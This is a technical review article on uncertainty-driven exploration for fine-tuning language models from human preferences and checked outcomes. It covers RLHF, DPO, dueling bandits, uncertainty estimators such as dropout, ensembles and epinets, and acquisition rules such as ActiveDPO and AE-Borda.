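# Uncertainty-driven exploration in fine-tuning language models from preferences and checked outcomes

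## Fine-tuning from feedback, and why the choice of examples matters

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data so that it follows instructions and gives answers people find useful. Part of that data is feedback on the model's own answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer instead. Uncertainty-driven exploration methods estimate what the model has not yet learned and use that estimate to choose which prompts and responses should get feedback next.

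Researchers choose examples carefully mostly because labelling is expensive. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) note that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 took 40 labellers and more than 100,000 labelled examples. They expect the problem to be worst in fields such as health and science, where only experts can judge the answers.

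### From demonstrations to comparisons

Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations, which are good responses that people write to a set of prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to give these responses a higher probability. The result is a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the limits of using demonstrations alone. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when users want something else, and one correct response rarely defines qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

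In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. Training uses only the prompt, the two responses and one bit recording the choice.

Learning from such bits takes an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$. Then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

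$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the rater is as likely to pick one response as the other. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine a response's absolute reward.

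A reward model, $r_\phi$, is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the labelled pairs. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival and grows when the order is wrong.

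Developers then train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses the policy produces, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was fitted on. Without it, the policy can drift into bad text that the reward model scores highly, such as the repetitive and overly verbose answers that Liu, Shi and Sun mention. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

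Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

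$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises, relative to the reference policy, the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward.

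The gradient of this loss gives one reason why the choice of examples matters. Each labelled pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The weight is about 0.95 if the policy has the pair in the wrong order by 3 units, and about 0.05 if it has the right order by 3 units. Other things being equal, a label that confirms the policy's ordering at that margin moves the policy about a twentieth as far as one that contradicts it, but takes the rater just as long to produce.

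### Outcome feedback

Where a program can check the final answer, developers don't need raters or reward models. The checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training raises the probability of responses that earned a 1. Liu, Shi and Sun observe that this changes the statistical problem. The signal contains little noise, but successes may be rare. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, nearly every attempt returns 0. The difficulty is then finding a correct response at all, rather than estimating a hidden reward from noisy choices, as with human comparisons. A checker also usually can't measure qualities such as helpfulness or tone.

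### The contextual dueling bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's payoff. In the dueling version, the learner picks two actions and finds out only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds a context, which the learner sees before choosing. Its motivating application is web search, where users' choices between two rankings are more reliable than absolute ratings.

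Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat the fine-tuning of language models as an instance of this problem. The prompt is the context, the two responses are the actions, and the rater's choice between them is the single bit of feedback. In their version prompts arrive at random, whereas Mehta and colleagues let the learner pick the prompt as well as the responses. In both versions the learner gets feedback only on the pairs it presents, which is why the exploration problem arises.

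The bandit formulation is more general than the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences, although each rater is consistent. Dudík and colleagues therefore aim for what they call a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, and they show that one always exists. Much of the work on language models nevertheless assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that every prompt has a best response.

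A learner in this setting can have either of two goals. One is to keep regret low while learning. With $y_t^*$ as the best response to the prompt in round $t$, and $y_t$ and $y_t'$ as the two responses shown, the regret of that round is

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y_t^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r^*(x_t,y_t) + r^*(x_t,y_t')\big),$$

and the learner tries to keep the sum over all rounds small. This suits a chat service that asks its own users to compare answers, since every poor response lands in front of somebody who wanted a good one. The other goal is a good final policy, whatever the learner showed along the way. It suits paid annotation, where a bad response need cost no more to label than a good one.

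Choosing good actions during learning can conflict with identifying the best action at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial on severely ill patients, who need the right treatment during the trial itself, with tests of a face cream, where only the product eventually sold matters. They proved, for ordinary bandits with finitely many actions, that the smaller the guaranteed total regret, the larger the error that must remain in the final recommendation. Low regret requires that the number of times poor actions are tried grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the fastest long-run identification of the best action requires trying every action in a fixed share of rounds. This result applies to the long run, and Bubeck and colleagues also found that with small or moderate budgets, strategies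 built for low regret can end with the better recommendation. Since a prompt has vastly more possible responses than anyone could label, fine-tuning probably resembles the small-budget case more than the long run.

"A good final policy" also needs a definition. Researchers commonly judge a policy by its average performance over prompts. In their theory, Mehta and colleagues use a stricter measure: how far the policy's response falls short of the best response on the prompt where that gap is largest. A learner that minimises this worst-case gap has reason to seek out prompts that would barely affect an average.

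### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

Suppose 100 raters have compared responses A and B, and 50 chose each. Nobody has yet compared responses C and D. A sensible forecaster would give a 50% chance that the next rater prefers A to B, and the same chance that the next rater prefers C to D. But one more label would change the two forecasts by very different amounts. If the forecaster began by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a vote for A would raise the first forecast to 50.5%, while a vote for C would raise the second to 67%.

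The uncertainty about C and D is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing information and more data would remove it. The uncertainty about A and B is label noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. In an example from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads and whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

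Many simple rules for choosing examples miss this difference. One picks the example with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's prediction spreads over the possible answers. Another picks the example with the smallest margin between the two most likely answers. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* that neither rule can distinguish a truly ambiguous example from one with too little data. Both rules would rank the pair A and B level with the pair C and D, and could keep requesting labels for A and B indefinitely. A learner needs an estimate of how much its prediction might still change, which researchers obtain from methods such as ensembles and dropout.

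The boundary is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can separate cases that previously overlapped, turning apparent noise into something a model can learn. With preferences, the missing feature may be who the rater is. If the 50 people who chose A are mostly beginners and the 50 who chose B are mostly specialists, a reward model that receives the rater's background can predict what each group tends to choose, while a model without it can only predict an even split.

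### What the learner can choose, and when

A learner can choose which prompts raters see. It can also choose which two of several candidate responses to a prompt the rater compares. Or it can leave the labels unchanged and change the training signal, by adding a term to the loss that pushes the policy towards responses it has seldom tried. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes this last approach, adding a bonus to the DPO objective that is larger where past comparisons give less coverage.

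Passive sampling takes prompts and responses at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the standard practice in RLHF, in which prompts come from a fixed collection and the language model generates both responses without using earlier feedback. Active exploration uses that feedback to select examples that are expected to be more informative.

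Whether a learner explores actively is separate from when it collects data. In offline training, developers first gather all the labels, on responses from the reference policy or an existing dataset, and then train. In online training, they alternate between gathering labels and training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts and draw the next responses from the updated policy. They also test a periodic scheme, between offline and online training, that retrains both models after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Responses from a more recent policy help because training moves the policy towards answers that the reference policy rarely gave, and an offline dataset contains few labels on those answers.

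Online and offline training each occur with both active and passive selection of examples. A learner can train online and still sample passively from its latest policy, or explore actively within an offline pool by choosing which ready-made pairs to label. Comparisons between methods often change both at once. Asghari and colleagues matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000, with a large reward model simulating the raters. But their method also trains online and uses a modified update rule, so the tenfold reduction in labels does not measure the effect of uncertainty-driven exploration alone.

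### The trade

Labelling an unfamiliar case leaves one less label for cases already known to be useful, and unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to which labels will help. Suppose a prompt has sixteen candidate responses. Two are good and hard to tell apart, and one is a garbled mixture of languages unlike anything in the data so far. Labelling the garbled response might remove the most uncertainty, but it would probably leave the policy's behaviour unchanged, while a label on the two good responses could decide which of them users get. Dwaracherla and colleagues make this criticism of infomax, a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain preference and so can use labels to refine the score of a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

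Sampling only familiar kinds of response carries the opposite risk. Zhang and colleagues describe how a policy can stop producing a type of response after a little unfavourable feedback, so no further labels arrive to correct the policy if the feedback was wrong. How much exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the current policy already produces good responses. If they are common, raters can pick them out of random samples, but if they are very rare, passive sampling may use up the whole budget before one appears.

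## Estimating what the model does not know

Researchers usually estimate how much additional labels would change a model's predictions by producing several versions of the model that all fit the existing labels, then measuring how much the versions disagree. The ways of producing these versions vary greatly in how much memory and computing time they need. Many methods start from a signal that needs only one version and therefore uses less of both.

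### Predictive entropy

For a model that gives each possible next token $t$ a probability $p(t)$, the predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\ln p(t).$$

The entropy of a language model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Computing it requires no extra parameters or runs of the model. The same formula works for a reward model's prediction of a rater's choice, where entropy is highest at a predicted probability of 50%.

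Entropy does not distinguish label noise from missing knowledge, and in generated text it is also high when a prompt has many good answers. Suppose a model gives four good names a 25% chance each when asked to name a grey cat, and gives four players a 25% chance each when asked who won an obscure chess tournament. The entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in both cases, but the model lacks knowledge only in the second. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) describes variety among good answers as desirable because it keeps a model creative, and links variety that comes from missing knowledge to factual errors.

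Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. An example in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) is "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has a different answer for every sport. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a system that treats high uncertainty as a sign of error will wrongly flag such prompts.

With several plausible versions of a model, it is possible to separate missing knowledge from ambiguity. Let $p_\theta$ be the forecast of version $\theta$, and $\bar p$ the average forecast. The information gain is

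$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big].$$

If two versions of the model both give response A a 50% chance of winning, the average forecast and each version's forecast all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. If one version is certain A will win and the other is certain B will, the average forecast still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's forecast has zero entropy, so the gain is 1 bit. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested information gain, plain entropy and a disagreement rule on simulated control tasks, using five ways of producing model versions. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five.

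### Forecasting two labels at once

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. That single probability could mean that people disagree about the drawing, or that they agree on a label but the network has not yet learned which one. Predicting two people's labels jointly distinguishes these cases, because the network would assign a high probability to matching labels only in the second.

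| | Both say rabbit | Both say duck | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: the drawing is ambiguous | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model B: the data are too few | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both models give each person, taken alone, a 0.5 chance of saying "rabbit". Learning the first person's answer doesn't change model A's forecast for the second person, but it makes model B's forecast certain.

Log loss measures this difference. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The marginal log loss scores one label at a time. If a person says "rabbit", it is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ for both models. The joint log loss scores the labels together. If both people say "rabbit", it is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ for model A and 0.69 for model B. If they disagree, model B's loss is infinite because it gave that outcome zero probability. The joint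 loss therefore also penalises a model that treats real disagreement between people as missing data.

Two agents can give the same forecast for any single label but different forecasts for several labels together, and the gap grows with the number of labels. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads on two thirds of its tosses. Another believes that the coin always lands on the same side, and that there is a two-thirds chance this side is heads. Both give tails a one-in-three chance on any single toss, but the first agent gives five tails in a row a 0.4% chance and the second gives it a 33% chance.

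Osband and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, a model with a small marginal log loss leads to choices no better than random guessing, while a small joint log loss guarantees near-optimal choices in any decision problem. The first result shows only that such problems exist, but choosing what to label is plausibly one of them, since the value of a label depends on how it would change other predictions.

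### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each random pattern of switched-off units (a mask) gives a slightly different version of the network with almost no extra memory.

Mehta and colleagues apply this to the policy itself. They take a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and compute every token's log-probability under $m$ masks. Writing $\ell_{ij}$ for the log-probability of token $i$ under mask $j$, the mean and standard deviation for that token are

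$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \ell_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^m (\ell_{ij}-\mu_i)^2}.$$

This is the usual sample standard deviation. The formula printed in the paper omits the subtraction of $\mu_i$, which looks like a mistake. If a token's log-probabilities under three masks are −1.8, −2.0 and −2.2, the standard deviation is 0.2, but the printed formula gives about 2.5. The printed formula would assign a large uncertainty to any improbable token, even if all the masks agreed.

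The next step is to add up the tokens. In the version of the method for existing datasets, the upper and lower bounds on a response's reward are

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (\mu_i \pm c\,\sigma_i) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $c$ sets how cautious the bounds are. Mehta and colleagues use $c = 4$ and switch off 5% of units. Their rules for choosing prompts work from bounds like these.

Adding up standard deviations in this way assumes that the errors on all tokens point in the same direction. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, a 100-token response gets a margin of ±20, whereas independent errors would give ±2. Long responses therefore tend to look more uncertain than short ones, partly because of their length.

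Mehta and colleagues also considered ensembles and epistemic neural networks (ENNs). Ensembles require several copies of the model, or at least several sets of LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. ENNs also require extra parameters. In initial studies, dropout and ENNs performed about equally well, and they chose dropout because it used less memory. They added a single dropout layer near the model's output, so the dropout masks vary only the computation in the last layers, and the estimate leaves out any uncertainty in the rest of the network.

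Researchers disagree about how well dropout measures epistemic uncertainty. An influential line of work treats it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which assigns each possible network a probability based on the data. Osband and colleagues cite later papers that found the approximation can be very poor. One reason for doubt is that developers fix the share of switched-off units in advance, and the spread of predictions across masks may not shrink as labels accumulate. Mehta and colleagues' own check on trivia answers suggests that the variances at least correlate with what the model knows.

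### Ensembles of small heads

A more direct way to get several versions of a model is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Osband and colleagues note that joint predictions improve as the ensemble grows, but that limited computing power often keeps it to ten networks or fewer. Even ten full copies of a large language model would require a great deal of computation. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed using such an ensemble for exploration during fine-tuning, and tested it on a deliberately simple synthetic problem.

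Reward models allow a design that takes less compute. One shared backbone, taken from a language model, turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Many small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward. The backbone, which uses most of the compute, runs only once per response.

An epistemic neural network (ENN) generalizes this design. It takes a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a random input $z$, called the epistemic index, and outputs a reward $r(x,y \mid z)$. In an ensemble, $z$ identifies the head. For each $z$, the Bradley-Terry model converts the rewards for two responses into a probability $p_z$ that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The variance of $p_z$ across values of $z$ measures epistemic uncertainty. If every head gives 0.5, the variance is zero, but if half the heads give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16 even though the average is still 0.5.

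This variance is closely related to the joint forecasts in the rabbit example. For a fixed $z$, the chance that two raters both prefer $y_1$ is $p_z^2$. Averaging over $z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_z^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p_z).$$

With the divided heads, the joint forecast is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The variance, 0.16, is the amount by which the joint forecast exceeds the product of the two separate forecasts, 0.25.

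Dwaracherla and colleagues added ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of Google's small language model Gemini Nano and kept that model's weights frozen. In their experiments, performance improved with more heads and levelled off at around ten.

The heads are useful only if their predictions continue to differ where there are no data. Because they all train on the same labels, their predictions may converge on unfamiliar responses too, and the estimate would then understate the uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues counter this with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. Before training, the heads give different rewards to almost every response. Training on the labels brings their rewards closer together on familiar responses, while the penalty preserves the differences elsewhere. They weaken the penalty as labels accumulate, so the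 random starting weights matter less over time.

A second technique, from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), makes each head the sum of a trainable network and a prior network whose random weights never change. Suppose the labels imply that a familiar response should score 1, and the prior networks of two heads give it +2 and −1. The trainable networks learn to output −1 and +2, so both heads arrive at 1. On an unfamiliar response, the priors might give +3 and −2. The trainable networks have not learned to correct for these values, so if they contribute little there, the heads give roughly +3 and −2, and this disagreement marks the response as unfamiliar.

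Asghari and colleagues built their 2026 system this way, using 100 prior networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, and 100 trainable networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024. A separate head gives a best estimate of the reward. After each batch of labels, the system updates this head and the backbone together, then freezes the backbone and updates the 100 trainable networks. The additions increase the parameter count of a nine-billion-parameter model by well under 5%. The system measures uncertainty about a pair of responses as the variance of the choice probability across the 100 heads.

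Osband and colleagues give some theoretical support for random priors. They proved that, for a linear model with normally distributed noise, training with a random prior and with noise added to the labels approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the number of dimensions of $z$ grows. They describe this result as a sanity check, and it leaves open how to set the priors for a real language model. If the priors are too small, the heads agree too soon, and if they are too large, random differences between the heads outweigh what they have learned from the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the scale of their heads' outputs by trial and error.

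The same 2021 paper introduced the epinet, an ENN that replaces the separate heads with one small network. This network takes the main network's features and a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the main network's output. On the image dataset ImageNet, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images. ENN reward models are still used, for instance in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which selects preference data for labelling.

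### Gradients as a measure of novelty

It is also possible to estimate uncertainty from a single model, by measuring how much a candidate pair differs from pairs that already have labels. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let $\varphi$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. The method keeps a matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s \varphi_s \varphi_s^\top,$$

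where the sum runs over the labelled pairs and $\lambda I$ is a small starting value. Up to a constant, the uncertainty about the reward gap in a new pair is $\varphi^\top V^{-1} \varphi$.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and nine labelled pairs that all differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The diagonal entries of $V$ are then 10 and 1. Another pair like the first nine has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs only by one unit in the second feature has an uncertainty of 1. The formula depends only on which pairs are selected for labelling, not on the labels, so a learner can update $V$ after each selection within a batch, before any rater has answered, and avoid filling the batch with near-copies.

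A language model has no short list of known features, so *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients. For each response, it computes the gradient of DPO's implicit reward, which measures how the reward would change with a small change in each model parameter. The vector $\varphi$ is the difference between two responses' gradients. A large value of $\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi$ means that the difference in reward between the two responses depends on the parameters in a way that earlier labels have not covered.

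A full gradient is as large as the model, so the method computes gradients only for the LoRA weights and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. In tests, using fewer numbers hurt performance and using more did not help. Lin and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length, because the length of a response affects the size of its gradient. The paper is inconsistent about whether the rule would favour short or long responses without this scaling. Even with compression, every candidate needs a backward pass through the language model, which takes more computing than the forward passes an ensemble of heads needs. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels cost far more than this computing.

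Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions, with three models of two to seven billion parameters. In each round the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. They report higher average rewards with ActiveDPO than with random selection or two earlier active methods. One of these, APLP, ranks pairs partly by the gap between the two responses' estimated rewards. It did well on Google's Gemma model but worse than random selection on Meta's Llama 2.

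These results need some caution. A single reward model for each task supplied the training labels and also scored the final responses, so a policy could score higher by matching that model's quirks. The comparison with APO, the other earlier method, is uneven because ActiveDPO drew fresh responses from the updated policy in each round and APO did not. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform alike on larger models and on very noisy data. In one of their comparisons, ActiveDPO's advantage had mostly disappeared by the last round. They prove a bound on the error in the estimated reward gap, but only for very wide networks of a simpler type than the transformers used in language models.

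Another experiment supports measuring uncertainty on the policy itself. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different sets of demonstrations, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that helped one copy most helped the other least. An uncertainty estimate from a separate reward model would miss this difference.

### A Kalman filter for reward models

Ensembles usually retrain on all the labels collected so far. The Preference EKF, which Zhou and Biyik introduced in September 2026, updates its estimate with only the newest label. It builds on the extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best guess for the reward model's parameters and a covariance matrix that records how uncertain each one is and how their errors are related.

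For a network with a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore allow the parameters to vary in only 200 directions, which they find from an initial training run or pick at random. The matrix then has 40,000 entries. To measure uncertainty about a query, the method draws 100 parameter settings from the filter and compares their predictions.

On twelve simulated control tasks, such as making robots walk and making a hand twirl a pen, the method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted preferences as well or better. Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration (whether events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time) on one task, and the method had the lowest calibration error of the five methods.

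None of these tests involved a language model. Most of the reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik write that it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models. The filter also assumes a single cluster of plausible parameters, which suits one rater better than a group of raters who disagree. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many people, none of the five methods predicted the choices well.

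### Testing the estimates

Joint log loss can be used to compare these estimators, but it works poorly for language models when prompts are drawn at random. Two such prompts are usually barely related, so learning the label for one hardly changes the forecast for the other. The joint loss then provides almost no information beyond the marginal loss, unless the test uses an impractically large number of queries.

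*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes dyadic sampling as a remedy. The tester draws two queries at random, then builds a longer list by picking repeatedly from those two. Because the same queries recur, a model whose predictions for later labels depend on the earlier ones can forecast the whole list better. The tester repeats this with many pairs and averages the results.

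Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this test on two reward models, one that gives a single reward estimate and their ten-head ENN, each trained on 40,000 queries. Their marginal log losses were similar, but the ENN's joint log loss was much lower. A single-estimate model can only multiply its separate probabilities, which treats repeats of a query as independent. The ENN was no better at predicting individual choices, so any practical benefit has to come from using its uncertainty to select queries. Later experiments test for that benefit using win rates.

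Repeating this test with human data would be harder. In the 2024 experiment, a simulated rater supplied an exact preference probability for every pair. Many human datasets contain only one vote per pair, and copying that vote throughout the list would make a rater's random choice look like a stable preference. A model that underestimated label noise could then get a misleadingly low joint loss.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found the same pattern on artificial classification problems. After tuning, most methods for estimating uncertainty did not significantly outperform a single ordinary network on marginal predictions. On the same benchmark, Osband and colleagues found that ensembles needed random priors to make good joint predictions when data were scarce, as labels are at the start of preference learning.

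*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimation methods for reward models. It evaluated common methods on accuracy and calibration, and found that the size and starting weights of the underlying model affected the results most. It also found that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. If one estimator outperforms another in a single paper, the difference may therefore be partly due to the reward model used.

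## Choosing which prompts to label

A learner that can estimate its uncertainty still needs an acquisition function, a rule that uses those estimates to score each candidate for labeling. The learner sends the highest-scoring candidates to the raters. Uncertainty alone makes a poor score because much of a model's uncertainty has no bearing on which response it should give. Researchers disagree about what else should count, and two published rules rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

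### AE-Borda

Mehta and colleagues developed AE-Borda (the AE stands for active exploration) for a dueling bandit in which the learner picks the prompt as well as the two responses. Estimating every comparison separately would be hopeless, as a prompt with 1,000 possible responses has almost 500,000 pairs. AE-Borda instead estimates one number per response: its chance of beating a response picked uniformly at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this contextual Borda function is

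$$f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim U(\mathcal{A})}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big)\big].$$

The logistic function rises with the reward gap, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest Borda value. The Borda value is also easy to measure. If the learner draws the opponent $y'$ at random, the rater prefers $y$ with probability $f(x,y)$, so each label is an unbiased but noisy measurement of $y$'s Borda value. This requires a random opponent in every comparison, which is suitable when only the final policy matters and not the responses raters see during training.

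The learner fits these measurements by kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar points. The regression returns an estimate $\mu_t(x,y)$ after $t$ labels and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x,y)$, which is small near points that already have labels. The upper and lower confidence bounds are

$$U_t(x,y) = \mu_t(x,y) + \beta_t\sigma_t(x,y), \qquad L_t(x,y) = \mu_t(x,y) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x,y).$$

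Each prompt then gets the score

$$\alpha_t(x) = \max_y U_t(x,y) - \max_y L_t(x,y).$$

The first term is the most the best response could be worth, and the second is the value the learner can already guarantee. The learner labels the prompt where the difference is largest. For that prompt, it compares the optimistic choice, the response with the highest upper bound, to a random response.

Suppose three prompts have many responses each, and only two responses per prompt affect the score. The table gives each response's estimated Borda value and the bound on the estimate's error.

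| Prompt | First response | Second response | Highest upper bound | Highest lower bound | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

The learner picks prompt B and submits B's first response for comparison. The most uncertain response belongs to prompt C, but its value is at most 0.60 and the other response to C has a value of at least 0.78, so labeling it could not change which response to C is best. $\alpha$ is also low for near-ties. If two responses were estimated at 0.70 ± 0.02 and 0.69 ± 0.02, $\alpha$ would be only 0.04, because either one is close to the best even though their order is unknown.

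When the labels run out, AE-Borda returns a pessimistic policy, which answers each prompt with the response that had the highest lower bound in any round. If learning stopped at the table above, and earlier rounds had given no higher bounds, the policy would answer prompt B with the second response, whose lower bound is 0.45, even though the first has the higher estimate.

### The guarantee and its proof

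The theorem bounds the worst-case gap, the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $T$ labels,

$$\text{gap} \le O\!\left(\frac{L_1}{\sqrt{T}}\Big(B + \Phi_T\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\right).$$

Here $\Phi_T$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $T$ labels could reveal about the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\Phi_T$ grows like $d \log T$, so quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the bound. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, $\Phi_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$. With ten dimensions and a million labels, $(\log T)^{d+1}$ is in the trillions while $\sqrt{T}$ is only 1,000, so the bound is informative only when prompts and responses have very few dimensions.

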